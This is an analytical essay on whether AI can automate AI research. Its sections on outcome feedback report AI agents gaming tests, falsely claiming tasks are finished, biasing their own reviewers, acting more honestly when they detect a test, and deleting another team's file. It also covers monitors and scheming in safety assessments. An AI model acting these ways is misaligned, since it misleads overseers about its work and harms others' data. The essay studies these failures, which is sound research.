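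Newer models may matter more than newer software. Opus 5.5's multiplier in TasteVal was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the experts rejected. In August 2026 Kirgis and colleagues were planning to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had, however, limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Such an experiment would be a fairly direct test of the dispute over transfer. If Greenblatt is right, models that score much higher on TasteVal should also get clearly better marks than 1 and 2 out of 6 on research questions they have never seen.

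## Can outcome feedback keep working above human level?

Suppose practice on measurable tasks does improve research judgement, and AI comes to match good human researchers. People will have helped a lot by writing training tasks, demonstrating how to do the work, and judging answers that no program could score. They can help much less once AI is far better at research than they are, because an expert can't demonstrate a skill that no human has, and may not be able to think of a task that is hard enough.

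A recent result in mathematics suggests that a check can still work after people have lost some of these abilities. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes the proof as a library of about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the result the next day. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) notes that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

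Human experts managed to understand an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Perhaps nobody will ever read all of the newer proof, but a program could still confirm it. People supplied the question, though, and Riemann stated it exactly. Some questions in AI research are equally exact, such as how low a loss a model can reach on a given text with a given budget. Developers have also relied heavily on human material to make models good enough to attempt such questions.

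### When the human material runs out

Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks examines what happens when that material runs out. Its "human-quality ceiling" is roughly the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. One example of such data is a researcher's step-by-step recording of how to design an experiment. Most improvements so far have raised data quality towards this ceiling. For example, filtering removes bad web pages, and OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training.

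Above the ceiling, AI has to make better data than any that exists. For example, it might spend a very long time on a problem, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. According to the essay, this will probably be harder but possible, partly because reinforcement learning already does something similar. If an expert writes a task that they can check but not solve, a successful attempt is already above the ceiling.

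How much developers would lose depends on how much they rely on human experts today. Patel thinks they rely on them heavily, and doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 much better at coding without experts. Greenblatt told Patel that removing the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference to AI research. He thinks training environments improved mainly because companies learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. He also guessed that companies spend ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only about 1.5% of it.

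Patel is right that an input can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, also reports a shortage of experts. He told Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that there are only so many top specialists to hire for tasks on resisting attacks, and that going too fast would "just produce slop".

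The other bottleneck Forethought describes is the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. They have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. By Forethought's estimate, they train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, there won't be nearly as much writing about it to learn from. AI could then be worse than people at using the methods it created, even if it matches them on older ones.

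A company could make up for the shortage of examples of a new technique by having AI write millions of worked examples. It could also stick to familiar techniques, but then it would miss some improvements. Human researchers have a milder version of the same problem, since they also have less experience with new techniques.

There are early signs that the tax is real. In Epoch AI's test, Claude Fable 5 did not match the results of a published training method, even with the full paper to read. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that on competition-style machine learning tasks, agents reached more novel solutions than medal-winning humans but gained less from them. The agents abandoned 6.5% of their weaker novel approaches and 16.4% of the stronger ones. This difference could be chance, since they abandoned only 12 of 92 in total, but they showed no sign that they could recognise a dead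 end.

### Is the handicap equal at every stage?

Forethought concludes that both bottlenecks would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, without the bottlenecks, AI would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. With them, each stage would take 50% longer (6 months and 1.5 months), so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. Forethought argues that the slowdown should be about equal in both stages because neither has human material to draw on.

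This is the weakest step in the argument. The same thing is missing at both stages, but replacing it could take more effort at the later one. Tasks that are hard enough for a better AI may take longer to check, and a second new paradigm may build on one that AI never learned properly. The effort could also fall if AI learns to do more with fewer examples. Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear once that happens.

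Whether a growing handicap stops progress from accelerating depends on how quickly progress would accelerate without it. Suppose that without the handicap each stage would take *a* times as long as the one before, and that the handicap grows by a factor of *g* per stage. Progress keeps accelerating only if *a* × *g* is below 1. In Forethought's example *a* is 0.25, so the handicap could almost quadruple per stage and progress would still accelerate. If *a* were 0.8, a handicap that grew by 25% or more per stage would end the acceleration. The table uses an invented first stage of ten months.

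| Stage | No handicap | Handicap of 1.5 at every stage | Handicap of 1.5, growing by 30% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 months | 15.0 months | 15.0 months |
| 2 | 8.0 months | 12.0 months | 15.6 months |
| 3 | 6.4 months | 9.6 months | 16.2 months |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 7.7 months | 16.9 months |

Forethought also describes a case in which passing the ceiling helps. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that difficulty has already been slowing recent progress and would end once AI was past the ceiling. Progress would then accelerate more than past trends suggest. The essay's author leans towards a sudden one-time slowdown instead, and would be surprised if the two bottlenecks made the explosion take more than twice as long. That guess seems reasonable for a very fast explosion but less safe for a gradual one.

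A reader of the essay raised the more basic objection that an explosion may not be possible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. Research taste has to keep up as the field advances, and a researcher who needs a huge number of examples to develop it will always be behind.

Forethought concedes that a lack of data could also significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place. It says that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise poorly. If that continues, developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research, or record researchers' screens as they work, before AI can take over the work. Forethought's confidence about the explosion therefore doesn't extend to when one would start.

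### Tasks that AI sets for itself

If people can't write hard enough tasks, AI could write them. In self-play, one model (the proposer) writes problems, another (the solver) attempts them, and ideally a program checks the answers. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried this on 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one, and the solver made eight attempts at every problem. The proposer's reward was

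(1 − s) × q

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and q is a score for the problem's quality. The reward was zero if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. A theorem that the solver proved in two of its eight attempts would normally earn 0.75q. As the solver improves, the same theorem earns less, so the proposer has to write harder ones.

After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it made about twice as many attempts in total.

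Although every answer could be checked, the problems weren't necessarily useful, so a third model, the guide, scored their quality. Without the guide, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems ended up with conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". These were difficult but did little to improve the solver. The guide also depended on people, because the researchers wrote its instructions after reading the proposer's theorems from a long trial run and noting their flaws. They expect a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, since the most useful kind of practice problem will change as the solver improves.

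*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces this judgement with a calculation. It rewards the proposer for a problem if training on that problem would move the solver's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a reference set with known answers. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, a model trained only on coding scored 2.7 points higher in mathematics than one whose proposer was rewarded for difficulty, though scores varied by about that much between runs. Somebody still has to choose the reference problems, and above human level these would have to represent skills that nobody has. In another experiment, the proposer was given its reference theorem, and eventually 96% of its eligible problems were near copies of that theorem.

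Self-play can also make a model worse. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), one method left a model 11.57 points below its starting score after ten rounds of training on its own questions. A method that rejected invalid and repeated questions left it 5.75 points above that score. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter on training problems led to irreversible collapse, whatever the reward. The difficulty is greater in fields without an outside checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a proposer in those fields can't use the solver's success rate to judge how hard its tasks are. An AI judge can replace the checker, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the judge's competence limits the quality of its rewards.

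AI research is better suited than most fields to outcome feedback above human level, because a task such as training the best model on a fixed budget can get harder without needing a new answer key. Varied tasks are also easy to produce. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that can produce about 99 billion research tasks. It combines a field, such as image classification, with a choice of datasets and of which parts of the training code an agent may rewrite. Some datasets stay hidden until the agent has finished. Agents did worse on these relative to a standard method, which suggests that they had fitted their ideas to the data they could see.

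Tuning on a wider variety of tasks seemed to help. When the researchers tuned an agent's instructions on 30 tasks instead of one, its rating on hidden datasets rose from 965 to 1,067 in the fields used for tuning. In other fields it rose from 983 to 1,024, but the error ranges overlapped.

All 99 billion tasks belong to 14 fields that people had already defined and chosen measures for. AI can probably keep making harder versions of such tasks well past human level. It would struggle where a check needs a frontier-scale run, or where progress depends on deciding that something new is worth measuring.

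### Practice that a data centre can't supply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI could automate AI research without quickly becoming superintelligent at anything else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects an isolated AI to raise its scores on its own benchmarks while gaining little ability outside them.

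Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the material to practise most kinds of work. The internet is full of advice about negotiation, but it contains few records of negotiators at work. Coding is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. As an example, Reed says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't much good at playing it. Better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, he says, because learning more from each example is no help when there are no examples.

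He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate. In a market, some of the information doesn't exist until real people make their choices, so even a perfect simulator couldn't supply it. Reed has the same objection to the idea that AI could invent an algorithm for learning on the job, since the AI would need varied real problems to find out which algorithm was best.

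In Transformer's article, Reed extends the argument to AI research. He says that skills such as running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects also come from experience, much of which nobody has written down. This is less convincing than his case about the rest of the economy, because AI research happens inside AI companies, where systems can practise on the real work and staff can watch where the systems fail. The largest training runs happen there too, but they are still a problem because each one costs so much.

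### Learning algorithms and trained networks

Forethought responds to arguments like Reed's by saying that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's learning algorithm for board games, mastered both. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. If AI in a data centre invented an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, a company would still need real-world data, but far less of it. For a typical job, 1,000 people could produce about 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

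Some experiments support the distinction. Oh and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a computer discover a rule for reinforcement learning instead of designing one by hand. Many agents learned to play games using the same rule, and the system kept adjusting the rule so that they learned better. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on unfamiliar sets of games, and using a wider variety of games produced a stronger rule. The rule also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover it.

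Other discovered algorithms have transferred less well. *VeLO* (2022) describes a learned optimiser that became unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters and did worse than an untuned standard optimiser. Few of the tasks used to create it were even a twentieth of that size. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) also notes that reinforcement learning algorithms often have limited ability to transfer to new environments. Forethought's examples may make transfer look easier than it is, because AlphaZero and the Transformer are famous partly because they transferred.

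The DeepMind rule was also transferred only between games, which have a score. Reed asks how AI would choose a learning algorithm for work that has no score. Forethought suggests developing algorithms on some digital tasks, testing them on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software, and then trying them on a few real jobs. That seems a good plan for office work, but it is less reassuring for negotiation or politics, where a few trials may provide little evidence and the result depends on how other people respond.

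Greenblatt would also train AI directly to adapt to unfamiliar situations. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested this on a small scale by changing the conditions of familiar command-line tasks. Models did consistently worse on the changed tasks, and a high score on the originals didn't reliably predict how well a model adapted. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both scores but left a significant gap between them. Adding changed environments to the training improved performance on new changes and on another benchmark. This suggests that adaptability is partly trainable, although adapting to a changed computer system is very different from adapting to a new profession.

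Greenblatt's other reply is that AI could transform the world without these skills. An AI that was excellent at designing chips, robots and factories could help build an enormous amount of new industry while remaining poor at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and Maxim guns but no idea how to handle Parliament. This argument makes the dispute about politics and business less important, but it doesn't remove the need for practice. Reed doubts that AI could design a better drone on its own without watching prototypes crash. Prototypes give measurable results, so outcome feedback would still work, but only as fast as physical tests could be run.

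### What evidence would separate the two views?

The dispute is mostly about speed. According to Transformer's article, one side expects a transformation to begin within months of automated research, while the other expects the necessary advances to take perhaps five or twenty years, or longer. Both sides expect AI to need some real-world data, so the useful measurement is how much of that data a new model needs before it becomes competent at work it has never seen.

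*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) explains why ordinary benchmarks don't measure how well a model learns from experience. A model that improves over repeated attempts may be recalling its training data instead of learning, so the test needs rules that weren't in that data. If Forethought is right, the amount of experience a model needs should fall steeply from one generation to the next, both in unfamiliar games and in real jobs. Reed would expect it to fall in the games but stay high in the jobs. A developer could also rank several learning algorithms by their results on digital tasks and again by how well they served real customers. Similar rankings would support Forethought, and unrelated ones would support Reed.

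The ceiling is easier to study, because data in some areas is already close to it. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small, as Forethought acknowledges. It would also help to know how much past progress came from better data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes measuring this separately, and in August 2026 Patel was working on such an experiment with a student, Jerry Han. They were training models with the methods of each year since 2019 on 2026 data, and with 2026 methods on each year's data. If data accounts for most of the gains, and most of the better data came from human experts, forecasts that assume the past rate of progress will continue beyond the ceiling are too fast.

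Researchers could measure the paradigm tax by training several models on text from before some technique existed. They could give one model only the original paper and give another model thousands of AI-written examples, then compare how well each used the technique. Repeating this with a later technique that builds on the first would show whether the tax stays the same, as Forethought's conclusion requires.

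## What goes wrong when measured results are rewarded, and is alignment research hit harder?

Rewarding a measured result encourages anything that raises the measurement. Better research raises it, but so do lucky runs, faults in the test and write-ups that leave out failures. Luck distorts results even when nobody cheats, though it is the easiest of these problems to correct.

### Picking the best of 100 ideas

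Suppose an AI system proposes 100 changes to a training recipe, and a program tests each of them once. One unit here is the standard deviation of the changes' true values. Suppose also that noise adds as much variance to the scores as the real differences do. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning change therefore scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5 units, above the average change. But luck accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average it also accounts for half of those 3.5 units, and the winning change's true value is only about 1.8 units above the average.

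A fresh test of the winner corrects the number, to 1.8 on average, because the luck in that test didn't influence the choice. To also get a better winner, the developer has to retest several leading changes before choosing. The table uses Hugging Face's $600 test and assumes the developer picks the retested change with the highest average score.

| Tests | Total cost | True value of the chosen change |
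|---|---|---|
| Every change once | $60,000 | 1.8 |
| Every change once, then the best ten once more | $66,000 | 2.0 |
| Every change twice | $120,000 | 2.0 |
| Every change once, then the best ten nine more times | $114,000 | 2.3 |
| Every change without limit | Unlimited | 2.5 |

Retesting the ten leaders gives nearly all the benefit of retesting everything, at a tenth of the extra cost. Testing more changes exaggerates the winner's score further, but still finds a better change on average. With 10,000 changes tested once each, the winner would score about 5.4, and its true value would be about 2.7.

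Faults in the test are a worse problem. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program, which then reports 10 units whatever the change is worth. A batch of 100 proposals has about a one in ten chance of containing one. A batch of 10,000 almost certainly contains one, and it will win, although its true value is zero on average. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the bug will produce the same score. The developer needs a different test or someone to read the code.

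In reinforcement learning, an attempt that exploited the bug would also earn a large advantage, so later attempts would exploit it more often. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a flawed measure or a reward that the model could tamper with. Models trained on these games often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Anthropic's automated researchers found several loopholes in their own scoring without such training.

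### Work that looks finished

Rewarding measured results can also train a model to describe its work misleadingly. Greenblatt reported seeing this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large, difficult tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would skip the trickier parts, say it had finished, and give a long list of what it had done. When he asked it to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning them. Yet if he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Opus 4.6 was better at finishing, but he saw it cheat more, perhaps because he was giving it harder tasks.

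Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He guesses that it comes from poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. A grader may notice a part the model got wrong but overlook one it left out. If so, leaving a part out without mentioning it earns more reward than an honest failure. He thinks the models have picked up a jumble of habits that scored well, and he doesn't think they have a secret plan.

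Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but not reliably. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Some write-ups fooled reviewers whom Greenblatt had told to look for exactly the kind of cheating involved. Runs in which the model cheated also got less done but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress.

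However, as Redwood Research's essay acknowledges, many people at AI companies think current models are well aligned, and Anthropic's reports on these two models give that impression. Views may differ partly because people use the models differently. Greenblatt often leaves agents running unattended on tasks at the limit of their ability, and he expects programmers who work closely with a model on ordinary code to see much less misbehaviour. He also admits it is often hard to tell misbehaviour from lack of skill.

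Other readers thought he was being too generous. One argued that a model trying to get what training would have rewarded explains everything he saw, with no need to assume subconscious habits. Another was more worried that once developers fix the visible problem, models might seem well aligned while still giving answers to hard alignment questions that only look good, both to people and to the models themselves.

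Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced on work like his, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist on work that experts disagree about and no program can check. Newer models wrote misleading reports in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which suggests that the behaviour had not gone away by the autumn.

### Siding with the grader

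It's hard to tell from behaviour alone what a model has learned to aim at. If a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the developer's aims and a model that pursues high grades will behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The more the copies' behaviour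 depended on what they had read about the grader, the more reward-seeking the researchers judged the model to be.

They did this with versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
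| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared, with varying strength, in 14 coding evaluations where the disagreement was about something trivial, such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents described a disagreement between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run. So reinforcement learning seems to have made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to whatever it had read. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

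These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that released models get, so the percentages don't describe a released model. But Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that more training will remove the tendency. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets a high score, so training doesn't penalise the guessing. If developers do penalise a bad action, the model may learn only that graders penalise that action in that setting.

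More varied training may even make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, greater variety favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts very rare.

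Simple counting shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts spread evenly over ten environments. A trick that works in only one of them has 10,000 chances to earn reward. With 10,000 environments, the same trick has ten chances. In either case, working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all 100,000 attempts.

This complicates Greenblatt's plan, which relies on thousands of varied environments so that training will favour good research habits over memorised tricks. Good habits spread because they help in almost every environment, but guessing what the grader checks also helps in almost every environment. The framework doesn't imply that reward-seeking must prevail over good research habits. If the graders are accurate, good research also earns reward in every environment, and training might strengthen both.

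### How often do models cheat now?

At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

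Cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. The leading developers seem to have found ways to reduce it a lot, at least on tasks like these.

The low rates could also mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In other runs, Fable 5.2 reported using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The difference was so subtle that peralice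 at first mistook the grader's reports of cheating for a bug.

Task difficulty also matters. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' reports on two models from spring 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Frontier research includes many tasks that nobody knows to be possible, so these rates are more relevant to automated research than the rates on ordinary office tasks.

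Cheating also distorts estimates of how capable models are. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. If that happens in evaluations of research ability, a developer could think it has automated more of its research than it has.

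### Why false results slow capability research but may not stop it

Suppose an AI system reports a new optimiser whose low loss came from training on the test text. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists training on the test set among the things current models routinely do. Lies about loss are hard to keep up, though, because a developer who uses the optimiser in its next model won't get the promised improvement. The developer can also measure the loss on text written after the training data was collected, which the model can't have seen.

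False results can still waste time and money. A fault that shows up in a small test wastes a day and perhaps $1,200. If the false result is one of thirty changes in a frontier-scale run, the developer may learn only that the model fell short of the forecast, not why. False results also spread. Greenblatt found that models rarely flagged earlier cheating when they continued work on the same project.

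Suppose 10% of the results an AI system reports are false, and each new project relies on ten earlier results. The table shows how much the quality of checking matters.

| Share of false results that the checks catch | Share of accepted results that are false | Projects that rest only on true results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 43% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 90% |

A developer working on loss, speed or benchmark scores can afford checks like those in the bottom row for most small experiments. In TasteVal, AI attempts were also so much cheaper than human ones that a developer could discard half of them and still save a lot of money. Cheating therefore seems to make most capability research (research that makes AI more able) more expensive without stopping it. The added expense would be greatest for decisions about very large runs, where a developer can seldom afford a second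 measurement.

### What would show that a model is safe?

In capability research, the next model's performance eventually exposes a bad result. The equivalent test in alignment research would be to give a powerful model real opportunities to do serious harm and see whether it takes them. Developers can't do that safely, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, the model's internal activity, or the behaviour of weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the model the developers want to use.

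Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong. They give four reasons why this is more likely with AI-generated research than with human research.

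If developers reward research that human reviewers approve of, they train away the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Finally, a solution for very advanced AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow, so nobody could find an error in them.

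The remaining reason is that AI researchers with the same parameters and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer has ten studies, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is false, the chance is at least 10%. Even if each study's stated error rate were accurate, a combined estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of about a million.

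Human science has this problem as well. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon it. They were able to correct this error because they could keep testing, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

This is an argument about what could happen, and nobody has measured whether AI-generated alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research of the same difficulty. Part of it also applies to capability research, where people judge plans and write-ups too. Alignment research differs most from capability research that a program scores, because reviewers' blind spots don't affect a measured loss. Some alignment work can also use measured results, as when Anthropic's agents improved scores for ten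 kinds of bad behaviour in small models. People still have to judge what those scores imply for a much more capable model.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful division

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is easier to evaluate than this suggests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. "Number go up" work, such as lowering a model's loss, is at one extreme. Normal science also involves interpretation and taste, but further experiments can usually settle disagreements. For what he calls conceptual research, including philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, people can only think and argue.

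A lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science. Researchers can train a model to behave badly, try to detect or remove the behaviour, and see whether they succeed. Physicists and biologists have a good record of judging such work, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, such as identifying new threats or combining many results into a case that a model is safe, because people have a much weaker record of judging that kind of work.

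Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. Thousands of AI researchers could test methods of supervision, study how models behave outside their training, and look inside them for signs of scheming. The first goal would be AI that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith thinks this is easier than making a superintelligence safe and would help greatly with that. He is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

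One reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. The reader had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they release. The reader believed that one of the measurements rested on a false assumption about what it measured, in which case repeating them wouldn't resolve the difference. Carlsmith answered that somebody has to think of that explanation, but experiments can then test it. The reader replied that this works when an AI system points out a flaw, but nobody can easily confirm a system's claim that nothing is missing.

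The reader's reply seems right to me about safety assessments, because these are largely claims that nothing important is missing. It is less of a problem for individual experiments.

### Helping people judge work they couldn't judge alone

Scalable oversight methods help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate unaided, often with AI assistance. A developer can split a large question into smaller ones, have two AI systems debate an answer in front of a judge, or train a model to imitate a slow, careful review so that the review takes little effort to repeat.

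Splitting up a question helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. Each step of a proof is either valid or not, but a safety assessment might depend on how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine answers that are probabilities and depend on one another, as in the example of the ten studies.

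Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He compares the task to asking a huge team of ordinary online workers to assess new research in string theory, which might be hopeless even if they could divide the work and listen to debates. But he points out that the first goal is only to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging a superintelligence's work. People also judge colleagues partly by knowing that they are trying to do good research. Developers would need similar evidence about AI, which is harder to get from a model that has learned to please its grader.

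The main alternative is to train on tasks that people can check and rely on transfer to those they can't. OpenAI has some encouraging evidence for this. It used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic conversations, and reports that the improvements carried over to other alignment tests and persisted under adversarial pressure. But people know how to score those tests too. For research judgement, Bowkis and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the results of honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will get better at designing them. They warn that the training may not help if the existing evaluations don't measure honesty.

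Researchers can at least study these methods where somebody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking non-experts to judge work that normally only specialists can assess, then comparing their verdicts with the specialists'. They also suggest having one team's AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Neither experiment would settle what happens when AI is better than every specialist, but a method that failed with non-experts would be a poor choice then.

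### If only capability research speeds up

Suppose measured results are enough to automate 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research, and AI does the automated part ten times as fast. If people do the rest at today's speed, one year would produce about 5.3 years' worth of capability research and 1.8 years' worth of alignment research. The shares are invented, but any large difference between them would produce a growing gap between the two fields.

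A developer in that position could slow its capability research, release models on weaker evidence, or let AI make the judgements that people no longer have time to make. Greenblatt expects developers to hand nearly all safety work to AI soon after it becomes capable enough. The AI would then need to be trustworthy on the open-ended work where he finds current models worst. Carlsmith thinks slowing down is extremely important even if alignment research can be automated, because the work will still take time.

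Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that poor evaluation slows capability research too. A model that cheats on code or flatters its developer's plans is a bad capability researcher, so companies have a commercial reason to fix those faults, and the fixes may help alignment research. But if developers can build much better AI by rewarding measured results, they can fix the cheating that shows up in those results and make money without solving the harder problems of oversight. The more fully Greenblatt's argument holds for capability research, the less reason companies will have to solve those problems before they need the solutions.

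## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what do forecasts assume?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how fast their work was going. They range from no significant speed-up to more than fiftyfold, mostly because they measure different things.

### Code and small experiments

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as they would have produced without AI. Anthropic suspects this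 is also somewhat too high.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR considers what eight times as much code implies for research. He argues that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. Researchers also do work other than coding. If a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and every hour of coding required an hour of other work, then even instant coding would only double the code they could produce. Eight times as much code therefore means either that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code has little value. One reader reported that AI let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

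All this code has made human review a bottleneck at Anthropic. Once writing code takes almost no human time, review can hold up the work even if it is easier than writing. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

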